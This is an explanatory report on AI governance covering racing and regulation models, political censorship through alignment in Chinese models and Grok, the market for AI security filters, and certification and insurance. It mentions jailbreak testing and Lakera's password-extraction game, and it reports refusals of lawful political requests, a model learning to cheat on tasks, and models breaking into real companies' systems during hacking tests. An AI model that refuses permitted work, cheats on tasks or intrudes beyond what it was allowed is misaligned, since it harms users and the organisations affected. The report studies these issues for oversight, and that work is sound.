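Regulation can address uneven adoption, but a rule that covers every company can still omit measures that matter for total risk. Six companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan concludes that the audits could lower risk by increasing safety effort but wouldn't slow the race, because each company would still gain as much from going faster.

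In the model, three racing companies that spend 5 per cent of their computing power on safety face a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. Requiring all of them to spend 25 per cent reduces this to 53.6 per cent, while a common limit on capability research reduces it to 4.1 per cent. The 75 per cent comes from another group's scenario, and Gan set the strength of competition so that the companies would race at the assumed speed. The comparison therefore shows how speed could matter more than safety spending, but the percentages are not forecasts.

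A rule can also apply to the wrong companies. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a company that develops general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it for a use such as medical screening. The developer invests in safety first, and the specialist can then add more. They share revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product. A regulator may set a minimum level of safety for either company or both.

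In their main example, the final product has a safety level of 0.5 without regulation. If the regulator requires the specialist alone to reach 0.49, the final level falls to 0.49, even though the unregulated product already met the requirement. The level falls because the general-purpose developer can now do less, knowing that the specialist has to make up the difference or leave the market.

A fall of 0.01 is tiny, but larger ones are possible under Laufer and colleagues' formulas. If the two companies split the revenue evenly and can't renegotiate, each contributes 0.25 without regulation, for a total of 0.5. Once the specialist has to reach 0.49, the developer contributes nothing. The developer also contributes nothing under any other minimum between 0.375 and 0.5, so a requirement of 0.38 would cut the product's safety by almost a quarter.

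A minimum at or above the unregulated level can't backfire in this way. Setting minimums for both companies can work even better. With minimums of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist, safety doubles to 1 and both companies earn more than they did without regulation. Neither would have made the extra investment alone, because it couldn't rely on the other to invest more too.

The mechanism resembles risk compensation, except that one company's safety work replaces another's and nobody builds anything more capable. It could matter if a law required banks and hospitals to install safety classifiers but placed no requirements on the companies whose models they use. Laufer and colleagues have no data on whether this happens. The effect can occur only if the general-purpose developer was already investing in safety voluntarily, since otherwise it has no investment to cut.

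### How thin the evidence is

Nobody appears to have measured risk compensation in AI development. The usual example is RLHF, which makes models more reliable and so may have made companies comfortable releasing more capable ones. *notes on risk compensation* raises this possibility and asks readers for any attempt to estimate the effect.

The essay briefly reports mixed evidence from other technologies. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Studies of American NASCAR racing apparently found that drivers compensated especially strongly. However, many studies in other areas, including some follow-ups to Peltzman's, found little or no compensation. The author suspects that some of these studies missed slow changes in behaviour. This is possible, but it makes the theory harder to refute.

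A racing driver can win by going slightly faster, while a commuter saves only a minute. AI companies in a close race may be more like racing drivers, but this is only an analogy, and companies also answer to customers, insurers and courts.

An experiment on an imaginary AI race provides some indirect evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put 338 participants into pairs and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step, while an unsafe one moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

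The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no difference between the 60 and 90 per cent groups. This counts somewhat against risk compensation, because people didn't choose unsafe development more often when it was less dangerous. Unsafe choices were more common in the 10 per cent group, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after the first round.

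Participants responded more to each other. In the fullest analysis, an unsafe choice by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round by about 80 per cent. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was significant in one version of the analysis and not another. The researchers looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so the patterns need to be confirmed in a new experiment. A short game with paid participants also differs greatly from a company's decision about whether to release a model.

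### Estimating the effect for one technique

With so little general evidence, a researcher has to look at the particular developer and technique. It is most useful to find out what the developer is holding back because of the risk in question. If it is holding back nothing, it has little room to offset the technique's benefit by taking more risk. If it is keeping a more capable model off the market, the researcher should ask whether the technique would make that model look safe enough to release, and whether any rule would still prevent the release.

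Researchers can also calculate how much extra activity would cancel the benefit. In Anthropic's tests, its first classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks by a factor of almost 20. If real attackers had the same success rates, total harm would still fall unless the number of attempts multiplied by the average harm from each success grew about twentyfold. More users alone probably wouldn't cause that increase, but it might happen if the company trusted the classifiers enough to release a new model that could guide a beginner through making a weapon.

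## Recognising when governments and owners use alignment for political control

Governments and company owners sometimes use AI safety techniques to control what chatbots say about politics. These cases can be hard to recognise because safety techniques suppress or alter some output even when used as intended, and a user who gets a refusal can't tell who wanted it or why.

### Two criteria and some hard cases

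Ball and Hackemann's test covers only uses that count as misuse even on the strictest definition, and they don't try to settle where free speech ends. A use meets the test if it either violates internationally recognised human rights or serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see nor contest the decision.

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights helps in applying the first criterion, because this treaty is more specific than the Universal Declaration about which restrictions are allowed. Article 19 protects the right to seek, receive and impart information, but permits restrictions that are set out in law and necessary for aims such as public order or the rights of others. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a study by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, adds that the UN's Human Rights Committee gives political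 expression especially strong protection and regards laws that punish criticism of a government as incompatible with the treaty.

Suppose a country requires chatbots to refuse requests for material that incites hatred against a religious minority. This isn't misuse under the first criterion, because Article 20 of the same treaty requires states to prohibit such incitement. If the country's definition of hatred also covers insults to the cabinet, the filter does count as misuse under that criterion. Researchers can therefore learn much more from a sample of what the filter blocks than from the name of the law. Some cases will remain disputed. Holocaust denial, for example, is a crime in Germany but legal in the United States. Ball and Hackemann accept that anyone who judges such cases will be influenced by their own background.

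The Oversight Board recorded a refusal that is harder to classify. When its researchers asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro for a flyer to use in protests against the King of Thailand, the model replied that it could not violate lèse-majesté laws, which forbid insulting the monarch. A company could say that it was only respecting Thai law, but the researchers sent the request from Australia to computers mainly in the United States, where that law doesn't apply, and the law itself conflicts with the treaty. The refusal had the effect that the first criterion describes, though possibly nobody at Google intended it. The Board also warns that a model's explanation for a refusal is not reliable evidence of the cause.

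Human rights treaties bind states, while companies have only a responsibility to respect those rights under a set of UN principles. The second criterion is therefore more useful for companies, but read literally it covers too much. An airline's chatbot that won't discuss other airlines' fares serves a private interest, and the rule is probably in a system prompt that customers never see. Few people would call this misuse, because customers lose little, know whose chatbot it is, and can open another website. A general-purpose assistant that quietly left out criticism of its owner would be a more serious case, even if that also took only one line in a system prompt. To apply the criterion, researchers need to know how much users lose and how easily they could notice and go elsewhere.

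### What China requires

China's government sets alignment targets by law and leaves companies to work out how to meet them. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) summarises its rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Under Article 17, services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms before release. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

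To prepare for the assessment, companies reportedly need the large sets of test questions and refusal prompts described earlier. The state also supplies training material, including a "mainstream values corpus" developed by the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. In 2023 the authorities blocked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. During a campaign in 2025, the regulator reported that several companies had made their filters more accurate at blocking "politically sensitive and pornographic content", which the companies evidently treated as one engineering task.

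The rules also protect privacy and public safety, so not everything that Chinese developers do to comply with them counts as repurposing. But the parts that forbid criticism of the government clearly meet the first criterion.

### Measuring refusals in Chinese models

Pan and Xu tested four Chinese models and five American ones on 145 questions about Chinese politics. They based the questions on events censored on social media, reports by Human Rights Watch, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. They generally asked each model each question in 100 separate conversations. In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the questions, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The highest rate for an American model was 2.8 per cent.

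Some answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while imprisoned for calling for democratic reforms, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Completely wrong answers made up 8 to 22 per cent of the total for Chinese models and 6 to 10 per cent for the others. Refusals are stronger evidence of political control, because these ranges overlap and models also give false answers when they lack information.

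Censored training data could explain part of the gap, since a model trained on Chinese text has seen little about forbidden subjects. If it explained the whole gap, the Chinese models should have refused far less in English. They did refuse less, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The gap also narrowed on 30 less sensitive questions, so it is unlikely that the Chinese models were simply worse. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model released before the rules took effect, refused least. This is consistent with regulation increasing refusals, but ChatGLM is a single model, and it came from a university. Pan and Xu say their study doesn't prove that the rules caused the refusals.

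Researchers can distinguish political refusals from safety refusals by changing one political detail of a request and checking whether the answer changes. Instructions for making a poison are equally dangerous in Paris and Beijing, so a model that refuses because of the danger should refuse whichever city the request mentions. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) uses a related method, which removes the political content from a prompt and treats a fall in refusals as a sign of censorship.

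For *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, a preprint from September, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activities, such as organising a petition. The requests came in sets of three, with one version for China, one for a foreign democracy and one for an invented country. The versions differed only in the names of the cities and the government. The table shows the share of requests that each group of four models refused when asked in English.

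| Models developed in | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented country |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| United States | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

In one example, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city, but directed the user to official channels when asked about Chinese cities.

The experiment also tested which kinds of political requests the models refuse. Earlier research found that censors of Chinese social media tolerate much criticism but remove posts that could bring people together to act. The Chinese models showed a similar pattern, refusing 59.7 per cent of requests for help with mobilising people and 32.6 per cent of requests that only expressed an opinion. They refused 53.7 per cent of requests to mobilise people in support of the government, against 23.6 per cent for supportive opinions.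 When the request had no political content, mobilisation raised refusals by only 8 percentage points. A developer worried about offensive or dangerous content would have little reason to block a peaceful pro-government rally, so this pattern is clearer evidence of political control than a high refusal rate alone.

The models were also less selective than human censors. They refused 42 per cent of requests that criticised a government without mobilising anyone. When asked only to classify such requests, three of the four models correctly labelled them as non-mobilising about 95 per cent of the time, so those three could usually tell the difference. Companies may block too much because the penalty for blocking too little is worse. Liu and colleagues point out that this has a drawback for the government, which learns about local grievances from the criticism it tolerates.

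Counting only refusals can understate or overstate political restrictions. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap in refusals between requests about China and requests about foreign countries fell from 62 points to about 20, partly because the models more often avoided requests without openly refusing them. They did this in 23 per cent of political answers in Chinese and 2 per cent in English. The researchers also compared how the two groups of models handled harmful political requests and equally severe non-political ones. The Chinese models appeared to be stricter specifically about politics, by 18 points, but with so few models this could easily be chance, and the difference disappeared when two of the American models were left out. The comparison within each model is much better evidence because a model's general caution can't explain it.

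*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, also very often refused to answer questions about political figures when asked in Russian.

### When nobody ordered the refusal

The American models in Liu and colleagues' experiment also refused more often when a request concerned China, although no American law requires this. Changing the country in a request therefore shows that a model treats two political requests differently, but not who wanted it to.

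The Oversight Board found the same problem on a larger scale when it asked ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI for flyers and poems criticising leaders and governments. On average, the models refused 14 per cent of requests about countries with permissive speech laws and 34 per cent of requests about countries with restrictive ones. According to AP's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026), Claude would write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles but declined to write one against the leaders of China, Thailand or Saudi Arabia. Some models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders but did not apply it to leaders of freer countries.

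The Board used a small number of prompts and couldn't determine why responses differed between countries. One possible cause is a rule meant to protect users. Claude Opus 4 explained one refusal partly by saying that protest material could put people at risk, and carrying a flyer against the crown prince in Riyadh is certainly more dangerous than carrying one against the king in London. But such a rule would also deny the flyer to a Saudi exile in Sydney, who needs it more than most people do.

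Training data is another possible cause, and the evidence for its influence is better. For *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched the Chinese part of a large public training dataset for articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found substantial overlap in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent of that part. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share was between 3 and 24 per cent. Commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic could also complete some distinctive phrases from state media word for word, which suggests that the phrases were in their training data.

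To test the effect, the researchers gave Llama 2, an open model from Meta, extra training on the scripted articles. After only 6,400 articles, almost 80 per cent of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. Training on other Chinese text had a weaker effect. The original model answered yes when asked whether China was an autocracy, while the model with the most extra training on scripted articles called China a democracy.

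Waight and colleagues then asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English. Human judges, who saw both answers in the same language, found the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China 75 per cent of the time. For questions that weren't about China, their choices split almost evenly. Across 37 countries whose language is spoken mostly within their borders, models also tended to give more favourable answers about a government in its own language if it controlled the media more tightly. The 37-country comparison shows only a correlation, and nobody outside the companies knows exactly what the commercial models were trained on, but the experiment with Llama makes the explanation plausible.

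Ball and Hackemann treat this as misuse of alignment spreading from one country to models made elsewhere. That stretches the term, since state newspapers are not a safety technique and existed long before chatbots. The effect matters here mainly because it can look like repurposing. It is also hard to correct without making new political choices. A developer could filter state media out of the training data, but someone would have to decide which outlets count. Filtering would also leave much less text in some small languages, since state media make up as much as 17.8 per cent of the web data in Uyghur, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026).

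### What happened to Grok

In 2025 Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with from Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI. The subjects included birth rates, left-wing violence and non-binary genders. Grok's tone changed quickly, and Ball and Hackemann report that this apparently came from edits to its system prompt.

Two episodes that year had worse results. In May, Grok began to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa, including in replies to unrelated questions. In July, it posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler after xAI had told it to be more willing to make "politically incorrect" claims. The company removed the instruction and apologised.

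Ball and Hackemann describe the South African episode as a deliberate attempt to promote Musk's politics. xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation and against its policies. It then began publishing Grok's system prompts. Suspicion of Musk was natural because he had made similar claims about South Africa, but the evidence that he wanted this change is weaker than the evidence that he wanted to change the answers he had openly promised to fix.

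Either explanation shows that hidden instructions can steer a chatbot with little effort, but the method is imprecise. A model interprets an instruction using everything else it has learned, so a few words about political correctness could affect its answers on subjects the instruction's author had not considered.

Musk's announced changes come close to meeting the second criterion. They served one owner's opinions, and users couldn't see the instructions. But users could easily see the results, and they could switch to another chatbot. The episodes became public because Grok's answers were so strange. An instruction to be slightly kinder to one party might have gone unnoticed for months. Publishing system prompts makes such steering easier to catch, although an owner could hide it by using post-training, which adds no text to the prompt.

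### The American government as a customer

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. Models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty when they answer factual questions. They must also be neutral and not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If a company breaks these terms and doesn't correct the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the company for removing the model.

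The complaint behind the order had some basis, since Google had suspended Gemini's generation of images of people in 2024 after users publicised historically inaccurate ones. The requirement that users be able to see any built-in judgments also addresses the secrecy in Ball and Hackemann's second criterion. But because the neutrality rule names only one side's ideology, companies can easily guess which answers will get them into trouble.

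In December 2025, the White House budget office instructed agencies to carry out the order by writing the two principles into contracts and asking for documents such as a model's usage policy and a summary of its training and testing. Agencies must also obtain a way to report answers that break the principles. These requirements are much less restrictive than China's system because they don't include a list of questions that a model must refuse or require approval before public release, and companies can still sell any model they like to other customers.

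The main risk is that companies will adjust their models for all customers, because maintaining a separate version for the government is expensive. Ball and Hackemann make a similar argument about access to the Chinese market. A researcher could check for this by asking the same political questions of model versions released before and after the order. A change in the answers would be hard to attribute to the order, because companies revise their models for many reasons.

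In early 2026, Anthropic and the Department of Defense disagreed over safeguards that Anthropic wanted to keep on the department's use of Claude. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the department wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes. Its officials said they had no plans for either use, that existing law and policy covered both, and that a supplier shouldn't be able to veto military decisions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that current models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without human involvement. He also argued that the law had not kept up with AI, which could assemble legally purchased records of people's movements and browsing into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life.

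When Anthropic refused to drop the limits in February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which it said allowed lawful uses while preserving similar limits. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public stance. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case.

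Neither criterion decides this dispute. Mass surveillance could violate the right to privacy, but a contract that permits every lawful use isn't itself surveillance. The department could also argue under the second criterion that Anthropic, a private company, was imposing its own views on an elected government. However, the department could see the limits before it signed and could have bought from someone else. The designation is harder to defend as an ordinary customer's decision because it also threatened Anthropic's business with other military contractors. As this case shows, a safeguard that relies on usage limits in a contract depends on how much pressure the developer can withstand and whether its competitors will accept the customer's terms.

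### Whether bans and courts make this less important

A government can ban the models it dislikes, as China did when it blocked ChatGPT in February 2023, but a ban alone leaves the country without a useful chatbot. China wants capable AI and has many domestic developers, so it combines the ban with rules for the models that remain. The ban makes those rules more effective because users have fewer uncensored alternatives.

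A refusal is also harder for outsiders to detect than older forms of censorship. Liu and colleagues note that researchers can find and count deleted posts, but usually only the user sees a chatbot's refusal. The objection is stronger for small countries without their own developers. Their governments may find it easier to block a website than to persuade an American company to retrain a model.

Another objection is that courts and constitutions protect speech in democracies. Ball and Hackemann agree that the American constitution would probably stop the government from ordering models to censor, but the same free-speech clause may protect an owner who steers a chatbot towards his own opinions. Courts are a better defence against a censorship law than against changes like those made to Grok. Government purchasing falls between the two, since an agency has wide freedom to choose what it buys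 but much less to punish a company for what it says.

European law gives more protection against private owners, because the Digital Services Act and the AI Act restrict some forms of manipulation and require companies to disclose information. These rules may be difficult to enforce against a foreign developer. None of these protections helps people in countries without independent courts, where Liu and colleagues' results matter most.

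### Whether inoffensive chatbots turn people against alignment

In late 2022, soon after ChatGPT's release, Paul Christiano worried that companies would use alignment to make their chatbots extremely cautious and inoffensive. People frustrated by this might then oppose alignment itself, seeing it as a way to make AI bland. He thought this would be dangerous because he put the total risk of an irreversible catastrophe from misaligned AI at around 10 to 20 per cent. Christiano treats alignment as a technical problem, separate from the question of whether a designer should want a system to discuss politics or write sexual content.

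One commenter thought the backlash had already begun. Stability AI had retrained its image generator on data without sexual or nude images, the new version seemed worse at drawing people, and some users responded by planning to train their own models. Another commenter argued that a backlash could be partly reasonable if alignment gave a few companies unprecedented power over culture. Christiano expected competition to limit that power, and said people who disliked particular uses of AI should oppose those uses directly. He also doubted that any technique could serve humanity's values without also being able to serve those of a smaller group, which is close to Ball and Hackemann's point about dual use.

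Stephen Casper, who works on AI safety, replied that he did not disagree with the worry but thought researchers focused on catastrophe had caused much more hostility by neglecting present problems such as discrimination, recommender systems and self-driving cars, which alienated people who should have been allies. His direct evidence was conversations with sympathetic outsiders who felt dismissed. One reader countered that the engineers who build AI regard many critics of bias as annoying scolds, and that catastrophe researchers would have more influence if they kept their distance from those critics.

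Musk's promises about Grok and the 2025 order support part of Christiano's prediction, because both were reactions to chatbots that critics considered too progressive or too careful. But both still involved steering models. Musk wanted different answers from Grok, and the order requires developers to avoid one set of values and meet a standard of neutrality. So far, the backlash has mostly been about who chooses how models should behave, and it has increased demand for techniques that can change their behaviour.

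These events are weak evidence for or against Casper's explanation, because he was concerned with a different group of critics. But they suggest that his remedy would have political drawbacks, since work on discrimination is close to what the order targets. Some of the most direct criticism of alignment has come from inside the field. Ball and Hackemann, whose paper won an award at one of the main machine-learning conferences (LMU, *The other side of AI safety*, 2026), want alignment research to continue.

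A third commenter on Christiano's post suggested that OpenAI should prominently tell ChatGPT's users that it had aligned the model to raters it selected. Users who disliked the answers could then blame the choice of raters rather than the alignment technique.

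## Judging what buyers, vendors and insurers do with safety techniques

Most companies that use AI have no safety researchers. A bank that wants to protect its chatbot usually buys a filter from a vendor, and the vendor chooses which research to turn into a product. A technique can reach thousands of companies this way, but buyers often can't tell how well it works.

A technique becomes a product when a buyer has a liability to reduce, a vendor can make a measurable claim about reducing it, and the two can agree on a price. A bank's liability, for example, might be a lawsuit over leaked account details or a fine under a law that requires audits. In September 2025 the security company CrowdStrike announced that it would buy Pangea, a start-up that filters messages between people and AI systems. CrowdStrike (2025) claimed that the filters stopped attacks with "up to 99% efficacy" and added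 less than 30 milliseconds of delay. There is no comparable measure for a method that stops future models from deceiving their developers, and few potential customers for it outside the AI labs, so the market will probably neglect it however important it is.

CrowdStrike also promised customers control over the topics people discuss with chatbots, and said ready-made safeguards would help customers release AI features faster. A company could therefore buy the same product to block attacks, to restrict what its staff discuss with chatbots, or to launch something it would otherwise have held back, so sales figures don't show why companies bought it.

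### What the security companies bought

Forrester's *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* lists eight such purchases within 18 months, and CrowdStrike announced two more in November 2026. Most of Forrester's prices are approximate. The dates for 2025 come from a list by Security Careers Help.

| Date | Buyer | Start-up | Price | What the buyer wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Cisco | Robust Intelligence | about $500 million | checks on AI models |
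| April 2025 | Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | $650 million | a new AI security line |
| May 2025 | Tenable | Apex Security | about $105 million | a way to find AI-related weaknesses |
| August 2025 | SentinelOne | Prompt Security | about $250 million | monitoring of generative AI use |
| September 2025 | Cato Networks | Aim Security | $300–350 million | controls on companies' AI use |
| September 2025 | F5 | CalypsoAI | $180 million | defences for running models |
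| September 2025 | Check Point | Lakera | about $300 million | filters for models and agents |
| September 2025 | CrowdStrike | Pangea | $260 million | filters for prompts |
| November 2026 | CrowdStrike | Fiddler AI | about $400 million | monitoring and explanation of agents |
| November 2026 | CrowdStrike | Dreadnode | about $95 million | simulated attacks before release |

CrowdStrike did not disclose the last two prices; The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike buys Fiddler, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (2026) attributes them to the *Wall Street Journal*. The first eight purchases total just over $2.5 billion. According to Forrester, the buyers wanted specialist staff and finished products, but most of all they wanted to avoid being the only large vendor with nothing to offer in AI security. Purchases made for that reason suggest that customers want these products but are weak evidence that the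 products work.

AI companies have bought testing firms too. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would acquire Promptfoo, which tests AI agents for security flaws (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). A company that uses Promptfoo's software to test OpenAI's models would then depend on a tool that OpenAI owns.

A large security company can reach far more customers with a filter than a start-up can, because many already use its firewall or other software. Forrester advises customers to ask whether the vendor will sell the new features separately or as part of a bundle. In a bundle, the filter has no separate price and customers have less reason to compare it with other filters.

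Lakera's filters show what a vendor adds to published research. The general approach comes from red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave and developers train a defence on their attempts, as Bai and colleagues did. Lakera collected attacks through Gandalf, an online game in which players try to trick a chatbot into revealing a password. SecurityWeek reports that the company uses Gandalf to train its defences.

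Competitors can copy that approach without having Lakera's data. Purushotham (2025), in *Congratulating Lakera on its recent acquisition*, says that Lakera stood out mainly for its proprietary training data. He runs Citi Ventures, which invested in Lakera, so he isn't a neutral judge of its quality, but he should know what investors were paying for. If private data are the valuable part, a vendor has a good reason to keep secret the attacks that outsiders would need to check its filter.

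### What customers get from interpretability

Far less is public about the market for interpretability, a word that covers quite different services. In November 2026 OpenAI named the interpretability start-up Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that would examine its models. Goodfire's researchers will analyse models during training runs for debugging and alignment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Their work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but Goodfire will also publish its findings.

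The two purposes overlap. For example, researchers might use the same tools to find out why a model has learned to cheat on a task and why it keeps failing at arithmetic. Fixing the cheating makes the model safer, while fixing the arithmetic makes it more useful and could speed up AI development. A funder who wants to know how much such a contract improves safety should therefore ask which problems the customer fixed with the results.

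Fiddler AI sells to ordinary businesses. Its software tests agents before release, records their reasoning and tool use, flags made-up answers and changes in behaviour, and keeps logs for auditors. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, called it "the flight recorder for every agent" and said a company needs a better answer than "the model did it" for its regulator or board.

All of these functions can work from what an agent reads, writes and does, without access to its activations. Researchers who study models' internals therefore shouldn't count Fiddler's $400 million price as evidence of demand for their methods. The functions are mostly useful for debugging and proving compliance, and they may also improve performance by catching wrong answers. A reliable record can help investigators after an accident, but an agent's written reasoning may not reveal what caused its behaviour.

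### When buyers can't tell good filters from bad ones

Suppose a company expects 1,000 attacks on its chatbot next year, and each successful attack would cost it $100. A strong filter stops 95 per cent of attacks and a weak one stops 60 per cent. These numbers are invented, as is each vendor's cost of supplying its filter.

| | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|
| Losses prevented | $95,000 | $60,000 |
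| Cost to the vendor | $80,000 | $50,000 |
| Most an informed buyer would pay | $95,000 | $60,000 |
| Most an uninformed buyer would pay | $77,500 | $77,500 |
| Vendor's profit at the uninformed price | −$2,500 | $27,500 |

A buyer who knows that half the filters are strong but can't tell which won't pay more than their average value. That underprices the strong filter by $17,500 and overprices the weak one by the same amount. The vendor of the strong filter loses money on every sale and eventually stops selling it. Buyers then realise that only weak filters are left and won't pay more than $60,000. Each buyer will lose $40,000 to attacks, compared with $5,000 under the strong filter. Economists call this a market for lemons, after George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of used cars.

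A buyer should be able to tell these two filters apart easily by trying 100 typical attacks on each. The strong filter should stop about 95 and the weak one about 60, and the weak one would almost never stop as many as 80. The hard part is knowing which attacks are typical. Google's chosen activation probe, for example, stopped 97 per cent of attacks in long prompts but only 58 per cent of a set of automatically generated jailbreaks, and a vendor could truthfully advertise either figure.

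Buyers can therefore learn very little from vendors' figures. TechRound describes Lakera's platform as having detection rates above 98 per cent, close to the 99 per cent for Pangea, but there is no reason to think that the two filters faced the same attacks. A footnote to CrowdStrike's announcement attributes the Pangea figure to internal testing. Detection rates also leave out false alarms, so a filter that blocked every message would score 100 per cent.

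Independent testing has not filled the gap. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five leading AI companies and six American universities. They report little or no published research on how widely or how well developers use guardrails when they build on another company's model. They also consider it nearly impossible for outsiders to verify AI companies' safety claims, because the companies don't share usage logs, incident reports or internal test results. Their sample ends in March 2025, and all but one of the purchases in the table came after that, so later work may have improved matters. For now, a buyer should treat a vendor's percentage as unverified and run its own test, using attacks and harmless messages that resemble what its customers send.

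Buyers may not learn much from experience either, because a successful attack can go unnoticed for months. Paying an outside tester helps only if the tester can report bad news without risking its own business. Anthropic has chosen the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a lab while doing other significant business with it.

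### Certificates and insurance

A certificate can help with the information problem if someone other than the vendor chooses the tests. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, has offered audits, liability insurance and a standard for AI agents as a package since July 2025. Its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that independent bodies, rather than Toyota, crash-test cars.

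The standard, AIUC-1, has six parts: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. The security, safety and reliability parts require simulated attacks on the agent as well as documents, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026). Mindgard sells such attacks as preparation for the certificate. BSI offers an audit of the company's policies and operational controls, which is another part of the process (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*).

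ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was the first company to get an insurance policy based on the standard. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that the policy covers what the company's voice agents do when customers use them, and that certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks. ElevenLabs told customers that agents built on its platform may already meet up to 75 per cent of the requirements. AI News relays the company's example of an agent that answers questions about property, which was certified in four weeks after further testing and some strengthening with help from ElevenLabs' engineers. If that account is accurate, certification led to at least some practical changes. The account would be more convincing with figures for how often attacks succeeded before and after those changes.

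Insurance could also give buyers the information they lack. In the filter example, an insurer covering every loss would expect to pay out $5,000 a year with the strong filter and $40,000 with the weak one. If the insurer could tell the filters apart, it would charge a customer with the strong one about $35,000 less, which is the difference in the filters' value. The customer could then choose by comparing the two premiums, without needing to understand the tests.

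AIUC provides insurance through the Lloyd's of London market, and GRC Engineer's *AIUC-1* (2026), an interview with AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani and an auditor, presents this link as a change in incentives. This is partly right, because whoever pays for failures has a reason to want strict tests. But AIUC also needs companies to buy certificates, and companies may prefer an easy test. If other insurers pay most of the claims, a lenient test costs AIUC less. Auditors who want repeat business also have a reason to be lenient. A buyer should therefore ask who pays when a certified agent fails, and whether the tested agent had access to the same tools and data as the one on sale.

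Private testing has worked before. Fire insurers funded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical devices, decades before American workplace law adopted such testing (Neely, 2026, *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*). AI products are harder to certify because they can change after the test. Legal 500's *Managing AI After Approval* (2026) warns that after a company approves a product, the vendor may substitute a new model or give an agent access to more customer data. AIUC updates its standard every quarter, but those updates don't retest an agent whose vendor has changed its model since certification.

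An insurer that can't estimate the risk can exclude AI losses altogether. Legal 500 advises companies to check their cyber and professional liability policies for AI-specific exclusions, but this advice doesn't show how common the exclusions are or which insurers use them. An exclusion may encourage a company to buy specialist cover and take the tests that come with it, but the insurer that wrote the exclusion no longer has any reason to care whether the company's filter works.

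### When the test itself does harm

In 2026, models from four developers broke into real companies' systems during safety tests run by an outside contractor, Irregular, an Israeli start-up that tests models' hacking skills before release. One test was meant to check whether a model could help a malicious employee reach sensitive data at a medium-sized company. Irregular's engineers invented the company's name without realising that it matched a real web domain, and someone had left internet access on by mistake.

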